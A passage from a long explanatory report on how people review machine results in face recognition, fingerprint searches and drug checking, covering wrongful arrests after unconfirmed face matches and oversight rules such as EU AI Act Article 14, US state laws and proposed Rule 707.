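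Phillips and colleagues also tried different gaps, chose 0.092 as the cut-off because it gave the highest average accuracy for these 73 people, and then tested the rule on the same people. Each person's accuracy came from the same 84 pairs too, so someone who was lucky on those pairs would seem both closer to the machine in accuracy and more useful when combined with it. To test the rule properly, researchers would have to set the cut-off on one group, then measure new people's accuracy on one set of faces and combine their ratings with the machine's on another.

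In the study's second test, with 184 people, a newer network and only 20 pairs of faces, smaller gaps again went with larger benefits. But when the researchers chose a new cut-off for this test, the best value was 0.188, twice the original one. The principle is therefore much better supported than either cut-off.

| Average AUC | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
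| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people within the cut-off averaged, machine alone otherwise | 0.969 | 0.975 |

In the first test, averaging every reviewer's judgements with the machine's gave most of the benefit, but about a quarter of the pairings did worse than the machine alone. In the second, averaging everyone's judgements with the machine's brought mean accuracy below that of the machine alone. An organisation that adopts this method has to test its reviewers and leave some of them out of the average, which may be harder than changing the software.

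The researchers also formed teams of two people, choosing the partners whose combined ratings worked best. These teams did about as well as selective pairing with the machine on the first test, but worse on the second. Randomly paired teams were far less accurate. A laboratory without dependable software could still gain from pairing two independent examiners if it knew enough about their abilities to match them well.

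### Averaging compared with review

In an ordinary review, the person sees the machine's answer and can discard it, so their judgement is less independent and any mistake they make becomes the final decision. Averaging the two ratings lets a confident reviewer overturn a weak result from the machine, but stops an unsure reviewer from overturning a strong one. If the machine's scaled rating is 1.5, a reviewer's 4 gives an average of 2.75, which is still on the "same person" side of the scale. If the machine's rating is 2.5, the same 4 gives 3.25, which is on the other side.

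This use of confidence is the main advantage of averaging, but it depends on sensible scaling. Phillips and colleagues set the scale using the smallest and largest distances in the whole test. An agency with a single new case would need fixed values from earlier cases with known answers and similar image conditions. It would also have to choose a cut-off based on the harm from each kind of error, since a high AUC doesn't determine where the cut-off should be.

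The method can add little when the machine is almost perfect, as it was on Mueller and colleagues' photographs. It may be more useful for difficult images, on which both people and machines make mistakes, though the study did not test surveillance frames. Phillips and colleagues' first test also had equal numbers of true and false matches. In a database search, the machine has already selected the candidates for their similarity, which may change both its accuracy on those faces and how its errors correlate with the reviewer's.

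### When agreement counts the same evidence twice

Suppose three independent features, A, B and C, each multiply the odds of a match by five. A person uses A and B, and a machine uses B and C, so each one's evidence multiplies the odds by 25. Together, the three features multiply the odds by 125. Someone who treats the two judgements as independent will multiply 25 by 25 and get 625, which counts B twice. If the odds were 1 to 100 beforehand, the correct probability is 56%, but double counting gives 86%.

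Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues built a mathematical model of it, in which *λ* is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. They show that someone who gives the machine's evidence full weight and ignores the overlap will become less accurate with its help if:

machine's capability / person's capability < 2*λ* − 1

Capability is proportional to the square of *d'*. When 90% of the machine's evidence overlaps with the person's, the machine therefore makes the person less accurate if its capability is less than 80% of theirs. For example, a person who is right 84% of the time alone would be right about 83% of the time with a machine that is right 76% of the time. The loss of accuracy is small because counting the shared evidence twice often makes people too confident in an answer they would have given anyway. This false confidence can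 matter more than the lost accuracy, since it may raise a suspicion above the probability needed for an arrest.

In the model, a reviewer who distrusts a redundant machine can be more accurate than one who trusts it fully, because giving the machine less weight limits the damage from double counting. Kong and colleagues conclude that an organisation should show a machine's output if it adds enough new information and withhold it if the machine is weak and redundant. They recommend letting a machine decide alone when it is far better than the people who use it. That recommendation considers only accuracy, and they warn against applying it to high-stakes work without testing.

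The study's own data offer little evidence that people double-count, and undertrust was the larger problem. The online workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight its evidence deserved. The estimated overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker AI. The results ruled out complete neglect of the overlap but could not show how much of it people noticed.

People and machines probably overlap more in identification, where they often examine the same two photographs or the same spectrum. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people's mistakes correlated with the network's scores, which is consistent with this. When the software and an examiner both identify someone, their agreement may therefore be stronger evidence than one identification but weaker than two independent ones, particularly if the examiner knew what the software had found.

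### At a spectrometer

The experiments on these remedies used faces, incomes, quiz questions and other tasks unlike drug checking, so we can only infer that the remedies would help people read spectra. A technician could first read the spectrum and record how likely the sample is to contain the target drug, perhaps on a five-point scale, before the screen shows the model's result. This would take little time, and the ratings would show whether technicians later changed correct answers to wrong ones.

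The tool should show the model's confidence with its answer. For the powder that was half MDA, "no MDA, 55%" would have given a technician more reason to look again than "no MDA" alone. Showing the nearest matching spectra, so that a technician can compare them with the sample's, is a promising but untested way to explain the answer. Technicians would probably still find it hard to catch a drug that the model missed with high confidence.

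Warnings should be about the result on the screen. For example, the service could state beside a negative result for fluorofentanyl that the model misses about four in ten samples containing the drug, and more if the drug is very dilute. Behzad and colleagues' results suggest that this would help more than a single accuracy figure in a training manual, but their participants also received feedback after every case, which technicians rarely get.

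Averaging a technician's judgment with the network's might work for fentanyl. The earlier estimates of *d'* were 3.1 for technicians and 3.6 for Ti and colleagues' neural network. By the formula above, the average would beat the network unless their errors were correlated above about 0.7. The correlation could be that high because both read the same spectrum, but nobody has measured it. Even when a technician agrees with the model, a service should treat the result as one reading of an infrared scan. A fentanyl strip adds a different kind of evidence, and ideally the technician would record a reading of the spectrum before seeing the strip.

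### At a fingerprint desk

Direct evidence shows that a candidate's position in the list affects fingerprint examiners, but the remedies still need testing. Examiners cannot choose a match before the software produces candidates, but they can mark the useful features of the latent print before opening the list, so that a candidate's print does not suggest features that aren't there. This extends the idea of judging first beyond what the experiments tested.

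The laboratory could then show the candidates without scores and in random order, and tell examiners that it had done so. A fair trial would compare this with the usual ranked list, using prints with known sources hidden in normal casework, as Dror and Wertheim's were. It would have to measure missed matches and time spent as well as false identifications. Until such a trial is done, a laboratory that shuffles its lists risks missing more matches without knowing whether it will make fewer false identifications.

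The software could show its scores after the examiner has recorded a conclusion. If it strongly favoured another candidate, a second examiner could compare both prints without knowing which one the software or the first examiner preferred. Phillips and colleagues' work on faces suggests that two independent examiners of similar ability would do better than one. Their face test included fingerprint examiners only as a comparison group, so it does not show how well pairing would work for prints.

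Averaging an examiner's rating with the software's score is further off. Examiners would have to rate their confidence on a scale instead of choosing between identification, exclusion and inconclusive, and the laboratory would have to learn how to interpret scores among candidates the software has already selected. The software selects those candidates because their ridge patterns resemble the latent print. When an examiner notices the same resemblance, it supports the match, but the search has already used part of that evidence.

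## What has happened when an unconfirmed match was acted on?

A second examiner or a shuffled candidate list makes it more likely that someone will notice a wrong match. In three recent American cases, police arrested someone even though they already had evidence against the match or could have got it with a simple request. All three people have since sued. Their complaints give only their side, and no court has yet ruled on whether it is true, but none of the three prosecutions reached trial.

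### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The fullest account of the police response is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed for Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber. An officer used his phone to take two pictures of a screen showing the security footage. The man's face in them was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU believes that police used these pictures for the face search.

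A week after the incident, the restaurant's manager told the lead investigator that the suspect was a regular customer. In December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed the result. The investigator wrote in his notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the ACLU, the sergeant didn't say how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

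The investigator phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. He says he told the investigator that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose, and that the investigator answered, "I'm convinced it's you."

Under the department's written policy, face search results were "strictly investigative leads", and officers had to determine identity themselves before acting. The policy didn't specify what evidence they needed to do so. In January 2024 an officer showed the manager six photographs, one of them Dillon's, and she wrote that she was 100% sure he was the man. Two days later, a search of licence-plate readers found no sign of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.

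Nothing more appears in the case record for six months. On 31 July the investigator applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application included the 93% score and the manager's choice. The ACLU says it left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance to Dillon's home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

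Some of these omitted facts were stronger evidence than others. The plate search was weak, because plate readers can miss a car and Dillon could have travelled another way. The scar might not have shown in such poor pictures. The manager's remark was much stronger, because a man who lived five hours away could hardly have been a regular. The investigator had heard the remark before anyone ran the search. The manager was confident in picking Dillon because she had seen the suspect several times before, so if she was right about that, she had picked the wrong photograph.

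Other checks could have pointed to the real suspect. The ACLU says the investigator never asked McDonald's for footage of the man's earlier visits or for its mobile ordering records, although the man seems to have ordered through an app. Nobody showed the girl any photographs.

The Jacksonville sheriff's office and Jacksonville Beach police each described a check that they expected someone else to make. The sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably "kick you out of my office" over an arrest based only on a face search. His office told WUWF that it couldn't comment on the lawsuit. Jacksonville Beach police said that prosecutors alone decide whether to go ahead with a warrant.

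It is also unclear which software produced the score. The ACLU's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) said in June that the sergeant had searched FACES, a database run by the Pinellas County sheriff. A month later, Dillon's lawyers dropped that sheriff from the suit and no longer named the system. Nobody can say how strong a match a score of 93 was without knowing the algorithm.

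### How a line-up repeats the software's choice

A photo line-up should test a suspicion that arose in some other way. Police place the suspect's photograph among photographs of "fillers", innocent people who look roughly like the suspect. If the suspicion came from an anonymous tip, for example, an innocent suspect would probably look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness who guessed would pick that suspect about one time in six.

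Face search software selects a candidate who looks like the person in the footage. Police then choose lineup fillers who resemble the candidate, but the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does. A witness with a vague memory will therefore tend to pick the candidate, even if the candidate is innocent.

Suppose a search leaves a 9% chance that a candidate is the right person, as in the earlier example of a database of 10 million. Suppose also that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked would then raise the chance of guilt to about 38%. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, being picked would raise it only to about 11%. These rates are illustrative, but they show that the same confident choice can be much weaker evidence of guilt after a face search. A line-up can still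 help clear someone, since a witness who remembers the culprit well may reject all six photographs.

Adding witnesses doesn't correct a false match, because they all see the same lookalike. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes the arrest of Jalil Richardson, whom software had rated an 85% match for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville. Investigators showed a line-up to the buyer and the buyer's brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in custody.

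The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office rejected the assumption that face recognition had been "the deciding factor" in Richardson's arrest. The line-up may well have persuaded the detectives, but he was in it only because of the face recognition search. Time cards, phone locations and payment records are better checks than a line-up because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

### Angela Lipps and a match from another department

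Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, where she says she had never been. A woman there had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo were investigating a similar case and ran suspects' fake IDs through their own face recognition software, as Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News.

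West Fargo's police chief described the result cautiously, saying that the software had found a "potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps" and that his department had sent this to Fargo as intelligence, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, and she became a suspect. That comparison was a weak check for the same reason that a line-up is weak after a face search.

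Fargo police had no face recognition software of their own and relied on state and federal systems. In Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had used the state system. He also said his department would not have allowed West Fargo's software to be used. The detectives therefore relied on a tool their department had not approved, apparently without knowing it.

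Lipps's defence lawyer obtained her bank records and found that she had been at home in Tennessee at the time, according to KVRR's *Fargo city leaders prepare for possible lawsuit over mistaken identity*. The charges ended on Christmas Eve 2025. The police were investigating a bank fraud, so asking for her bank records would have been a normal step.

Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, Zibolski acknowledged mistakes, said police had "overlooked" some steps and called this a training problem. He said the state's attorney's office had also reviewed the case. Under a new process, a supervisor could ask for more investigation before a case reached prosecutors. Lipps sued in September 2026.

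Searching with a fake ID carries a further risk, because even a correct match shows only whose photograph is on the card. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes an arrest in which police confused the person pictured with the person using the picture. Someone took photographs of a Jacksonville supermarket manager, whom the paper calls Nick, from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer who was posing as a child. Police used face recognition to identify Nick from the photographs and arrested him.

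The software had found the right face, but Nick had not sent the messages. He spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his children and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. More accurate face recognition would not have prevented this arrest. The police needed evidence of who had been using the account.

### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driving licence that the cashier thought was fake. The bank's cameras recorded his face clearly. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article in the Spanish-language legal daily Diario Judicial, a detective ran a still from the footage through face recognition software, which linked it to a police mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under a different name.

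The detective concluded that the profile belonged to Osorio, but the court record doesn't include his reasons. Because he had two names for one face, he should have checked whether both belonged to the same person. The images in the case also show obvious differences in head shape, features, haircut and complexion between Osorio and the suspect, though both were Black men with facial hair.

Florence police policy treated face recognition as guidance that could not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without further investigation. The detective swore that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that it matched the man in the video. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March, but prosecutors dropped the case in May after he proved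 he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

Osorio sued the detective, who denied wrongdoing and asked the court to end the case without hearing evidence. The detective also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they have violated a clearly established right. In November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith rejected both arguments for now. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

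At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Meredith has not found that the detective relied only on the software. But he saw "good reason" to think no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. The judge who signs a warrant is one of the last people who can stop a mistaken arrest, but can't question a face search that the application doesn't mention.

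In an earlier Detroit case, however, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, whom police had arrested when she was eight months pregnant (White, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*). A face search had led police to put her photograph in a line-up, and the victim picked her. The judge found the arrest troubling but ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

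The two cases differ in several ways, and neither decision binds the other court. Together they suggest that a witness's choice from a line-up can help justify an arrest legally even when it adds little evidence. Detroit police have since changed their rules and no longer make arrests based on a line-up that came from a face search.

### What the count leaves out

In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. Reason reports "at least 15" since 2019. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. The total has probably grown, because the ACLU's complaint doesn't mention Osorio and the Florida Trib reported Nick's arrest in September.

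Some cases take years to become public. Maryland police had an Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, arrested in June 2021, but the press did not report the arrest until April 2026. Any count of cases from the past two or three years is therefore likely to rise.

The known cases are also an unusual sample. Dillon, Lipps, Osorio and Richardson all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, and the last three had records that placed them elsewhere. An innocent person who lived nearby and was alone at the time would find it much harder to show that the software was wrong. Some disputed matches are never settled. Jacksonville police arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. He said the match was false, but he could not get enough information about the system to challenge it.

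The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate. According to the ACLU, police run more than 8,000 searches a month on Florida's FACES database alone, but nobody has published how many lead to an arrest or how many of those arrests are mistaken. Detectives who investigate a match and drop it rarely make the news, so the counted cases can't show how often the written warnings work.

These cases do show that a warning may not be enough. Florence and Jacksonville Beach both had policies that treated a match as a lead. The companies that sell the software take the same position, and according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*, nearly every user agreement includes a reminder to police that a match is only a starting point for an investigation. This puts the responsibility on the police but doesn't specify what a detective should check next.

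### Arrests based on a change of colour

Police also arrest people based on chemical tests that no laboratory has confirmed. An officer puts a little of a suspected drug into a pouch of chemicals and looks for a change of colour. A common test for cocaine turns blue when the drug is present, but some legal substances turn it blue too. Although these tests use no software, an officer whose pouch turns blue has to decide whether to act on a provisional result, as a detective with a 93% score does.

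In 2024 the Quattrone Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, estimated that about 773,000 drug arrests a year in the United States involve colour tests, and that about 30,000 of the people arrested, or roughly 4%, had no illegal drug. The 30,000 figure is an extrapolation, so it depends heavily on the error rates used to calculate it.

A laboratory could correct these mistakes, but a guilty plea can end the case first. Suppose someone can't afford bail and will have to wait 60 days in jail for the laboratory's result. If a prosecutor offers a 30-day sentence for a guilty plea, even an innocent person will get out sooner by accepting. The court then no longer needs the result, and the laboratory may never test the sample. In the Quattrone Center's survey, nearly 90% of prosecutors said they allowed guilty pleas without a confirmatory test.

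Guilty pleas also make the test look more accurate than it is. Suppose 4 of every 100 people arrested had no drugs, and 3 of those 4 plead guilty before the laboratory tests the sample. Official records would then show one mistake instead of four. Officers who see 99 of 100 arrests apparently confirmed have little reason to doubt the next positive result.

Houston's city laboratory found many of these errors because it kept testing samples after people had pleaded guilty. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Houston police had arrested Amy Albritton in 2010 over a crumb found in her car. After a colour test indicated cocaine, she pleaded guilty in return for a 45-day sentence. The laboratory later found no illegal drug in the crumb. Courts have overturned scores of similar convictions in the county. Prosecutors there stopped accepting most such pleas before a laboratory had tested the sample,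 and Houston police stopped using the colour tests in 2017.

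## What do laws and standards require of the people who review?

Houston's prosecutors and police voluntarily changed how they used colour tests. Legislators, regulators and professional bodies have also written rules for people who act on a machine's result. Most of these rules require a person to check the result, but few require evidence that the person can catch a wrong one. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers checked every pair of faces but still accepted about a fifth of the hardest false matches.

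### What the EU's AI Act means by oversight

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

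- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties are meant to make good oversight possible, but Article 14 doesn't say what share of wrong outputs an overseer should catch. Another article requires providers to state the accuracy of the system itself. The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because being aware of the bias does little to prevent it. Skitka's students knew that their flight aid could make mistakes, but on average they still followed about four of its six wrong instructions.

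*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For a face search, an inspector with a checklist could confirm that the screen has a "reject" button and that the manual mentions automation bias. An experiment would show reviewers known false matches and count how many they accepted. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives a regulator some grounds to ask for the experiment, but a provider with only the checklist could argue that the article doesn't mention experiments.

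### Two people for one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a face search of surveillance footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule exists because of the serious consequences of an incorrect match, according to the explanatory recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the recital, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and a log entry for each verification may be enough.

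A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 21% of false matches at the strictest setting. If two such people judged independently, both would accept only about 4%. But suppose half of the false matches each fool 2% of people and the other half each fool 40%. The average is still 21%, but both reviewers would accept 8%. The figure could be higher still if the second reviewer knew that the first had said yes, and the article doesn't explicitly forbid telling them.

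Requiring two approvals also loses true matches. The volunteers in that study recognised 67% of true matches, so two working independently would both recognise only 45%. Trained staff with ordinary photographs should do much better on both counts. The article requires training but doesn't require anyone to measure the result.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception includes the uses in which a false match can put someone in jail. Article 26 of the Act would still forbid police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a face search of recorded footage.

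### Which tools are high-risk, and when the duties begin

Annex III of the Act lists eight high-risk areas. One is biometrics, where the Commission's guidance separates remote identification from identification in which people knowingly take part, such as by using a sensor at a door (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*). Another is law enforcement, which includes systems police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence (SpringLex, 2024).

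| Tool | High-risk under Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face search of surveillance footage | Yes | It identifies people who take no part in the process |
| Passport gate that compares a traveller with their own passport | Not as biometric identification | It only verifies a claimed identity |
| Search of a database for a crime-scene fingerprint | Probably, if the software counts as AI | The person takes no part, and police use the result as evidence |
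| Trained model that reads a spectrum for a drug-checking client | Probably not | None of the eight areas clearly covers it |
| Fentanyl test strip | No | It contains no software |

A police laboratory that used the same drug model might come under the law enforcement heading, but only if identifying a powder counts as evaluating the reliability of evidence, which is doubtful.

Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement is necessary for compliance but does not change a system's classification. A high-risk face search system therefore remains high-risk even if a detective makes the final decision.

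None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy, gives 2 August 2030 as the final date for older systems intended for public authorities. A police force that already has face search software could use it until then without meeting the oversight duties, unless the software's design changes significantly.

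### American rules against arrest on a match alone

Before the Kentucky ruling in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case, several states had already passed laws that limit arrests based on a face match.

Washington State's 2020 law bars police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. For decisions with legal effects, it also requires "meaningful human review", which means review by a trained person with the authority to change the decision. An agency must test the software under operational conditions before using it for such decisions. Under Maryland's 2024 law, a match also can't be the sole basis for probable cause, and police must have additional, independently obtained evidence.

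In Virginia, by contrast, police can't use a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application, though a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence. The software must also have found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test. The state sets no minimum score for the detectives who review the candidates.

These laws should prevent the simplest mistaken arrests, in which police have only the match. They are less certain to prevent an arrest like Robert Dillon's, because a witness had also picked him from a line-up. A witness's pick adds little after a face search, but a detective could still present it as additional evidence. It is debatable whether the pick counts as independent under Maryland's law, because the software chose whose photograph the witness would see.

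Virginia's rule could make a weak line-up harder to spot. If the application doesn't mention the face search, the judge has no reason to suspect the witness chose a look-alike. A better rule would make police disclose the search but forbid them to count it towards probable cause. Detroit deals with the problem directly by banning arrests based on such line-ups.

ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill that would restrict the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Houston's police department restricted colour tests without a new law, but a later police chief could also lift those restrictions without one.

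### Rule 707 and the witness who pressed the button

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. If an expert relies on AI, the court can examine the AI too. An officer who isn't an expert could avoid this scrutiny by reporting what the software produced. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no federal rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit.

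Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. In the latest draft, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system with no idea how it works. The side offering the result would have to meet the same reliability standards as an expert. It would ordinarily need to call an expert to explain the system, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate.

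Under the committee's explanatory note, a judge should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. Good results on passport photographs, for example, would do little to support a match from a dark, blurred frame. The judge should also consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system, whether the other side can get access to it and whether someone can reproduce the result.

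The draft rule requires evidence about the machine, but it includes no test of whether the person who accepted the match tends to notice false ones. It would also apply only at trial, and none of the three prosecutions described earlier got that far. It could still discourage weak cases, since prosecutors think about what they will have to prove, but it would do little for someone who spends three months in jail before the charges end.

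The draft's scope is also uncertain. An earlier version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of basic scientific instruments. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines broadly enough to include any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards a goal people have set. A spectrometer's library search involves no learning, but it recommends likely compounds, so lawyers could argue about whether the rule applies.

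Commenters disagreed about whether courts need the rule. Some told the committee there was no problem yet to solve, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee set the draft aside for further study. The committee above it took no action in June, according to Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

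Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts who met the committee in October struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from "ordinary uses of software". By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

US constitutional law can require the analyst who ran a drug test to testify in person. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), prosecutors had called one forensic expert to testify about drug tests that another analyst had carried out. The Supreme Court held that telling the jury the absent analyst's findings as the basis for an opinion can violate the defendant's right to confront witnesses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules notes that lower courts are split on whether an expert may still rely on such findings without disclosing them.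 Questioning the analyst could expose a mislabelled tube or a skipped step, but it is less likely to reveal how often that analyst is wrong unless someone has recorded the errors.

### Forensic laboratories and face examiners

Professional standards come closer to requiring that count. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory that wants accreditation must validate any method it develops or modifies by showing that it works for its intended use. The laboratory must also set competence requirements for its staff, authorise them for particular tasks and monitor their work. Where suitable comparisons exist, it must compare its results with those of other laboratories, often through proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends samples whose contents it knows.

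The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate, so accreditation shows that a laboratory checks its work but not how accurate that work is. Proficiency tests are also limited, because analysts usually know when they are taking one and may be more careful than in routine work. Laboratories can avoid this by hiding test samples among real cases, as Dror and Wertheim did with fingerprints. ISO/IEC 17025 lists blind samples among the ways to monitor results but leaves laboratories to decide when they are appropriate.

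The Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice, which has had legal force in England and Wales since October 2023, makes accreditation compulsory for many kinds of forensic work. A court may take a breach into account, but a breach doesn't automatically exclude evidence. The code treats comparisons that depend on human judgement differently from measurements. To validate a method that relies on such comparisons, a laboratory has to show that its staff reach valid and consistent results. It can do this with proficiency tests, or by having a second examiner repeat the comparison without knowing the first one's conclusion. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring evidence that people catch errors. Article 14's two-person check doesn't require the second person to work without knowing the first one's conclusion.

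A laboratory could still meet these requirements without testing whether its examiners mistake a close look-alike from a database search for a match. An examiner may do well on prints chosen by a test designer but badly on a similar print that software picked from those of ten million people. To cover that risk, the test has to include wrong candidates from a real search.

For faces, the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) publishes voluntary guidance. It distinguishes reviewers, who make quicker comparisons, often to produce leads, from examiners, who make detailed comparisons that may be used in court. It recommends comparing faces feature by feature, such as the shape of an ear or the position of a scar. Its training guides are meant to bring people to demonstrated competence in each role.

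Practice often falls short of this. Edakoth and colleagues note that trained examiners learn not to rely on their overall impression of a face, but that many organisations use reviewers who lack formal training or don't have time for a detailed comparison. FISWG cannot make them change. A police department can therefore follow its own policy fully, with a person reviewing every match, without knowing whether that person reviews them accurately.

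### Drug checking has no accepted test

Drug-checking technicians don't have even a voluntary standard of this kind to meet. Estrada and colleagues, who studied New York City's service, knew of no generally accepted proficiency test or accuracy standard for infrared drug checking in the field. No central body accredits the people who train technicians either. Services have published guides to setting up a programme, but they don't usually publish their training and assessment methods.

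New York's health department therefore made its own rules. New technicians had more than 24 hours of direct training, practised on data with known results and shadowed an experienced colleague. They then began seeing clients, who knew that the technician was still learning. The technicians aimed to match the Pennsylvania laboratory's results on 90% of the samples from this period.

This unregulated service required a record of how often each person was right on real cases, which the AI Act and the American laws on face matches do not require. But the department chose the 90% target itself, and a supervisor had some discretion over what counted as agreement. Another city could pick 80% or exclude more of the difficult samples, and its clients would have no way to compare the two services. A shared test would make them comparable. For example, services could exchange a set of powders with known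 contents, including some with traces of fentanyl and some with a drug missing from the usual reference libraries.

Forensic standards would be a poor model to copy in full. A small drug-checking service can't afford two laboratory instruments and a quality manager, so requiring full accreditation might close it, and its clients would then take the same drugs untested.

### Should confirmation be mandatory?

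The strictest kind of rule would forbid anyone to act on a machine's result until a separate method had confirmed it. The argument for it is that people follow warnings inconsistently, as the cases from Florence and Jacksonville Beach show. A rule that requires a particular document or laboratory result is also easier to enforce than one that requires good judgement.

The case against mandatory confirmation is that delay can also do harm, because some drug-checking clients won't wait for the result. Suppose that 39% of clients would take the drug before the laboratory result arrived, in line with the Australian survey described earlier, and that the laboratory detects 98% of dangerous samples. A service that withheld all results until the laboratory reported would warn only 60% of the people with dangerous samples in time. With fentanyl strips, it could warn far more of them on the spot.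 British Columbia's services would also have to send the laboratory about 65 times as many samples as they do now.

The answer is less clear for a drug that on-site tests usually miss. If the tests detect 20% of dangerous samples, waiting for the laboratory is better than relying on them alone. Giving the early result and also sending the sample to the laboratory looks better still. If the same 39% were unwilling to wait, this would warn roughly 68% of people with dangerous samples in time, assuming the laboratory also finds everything the on-site test does.

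But an early "not detected" might persuade some people to stop waiting. If the share who took the drug too soon rose from 39% to more than about 49%, the early result would do more harm than good. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, which could determine whether early results are worth giving for the most potent drugs. Until someone measures it, a service has good reason to report positive results at once and to treat a negative result for such a drug as unfinished.

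An arrest can usually wait while police check other evidence. Robert Dillon was arrested about eight months after the face search, so police had ample time to ask McDonald's for its ordering records. Some cases are urgent, such as the search for an abducted child, but even then a match can justify finding and questioning someone before it justifies charging them. An exception for emergencies should therefore specify the danger that makes waiting unsafe. A general exception for cases where checking seems disproportionate, like the one in Article 14, could easily become normal practice.

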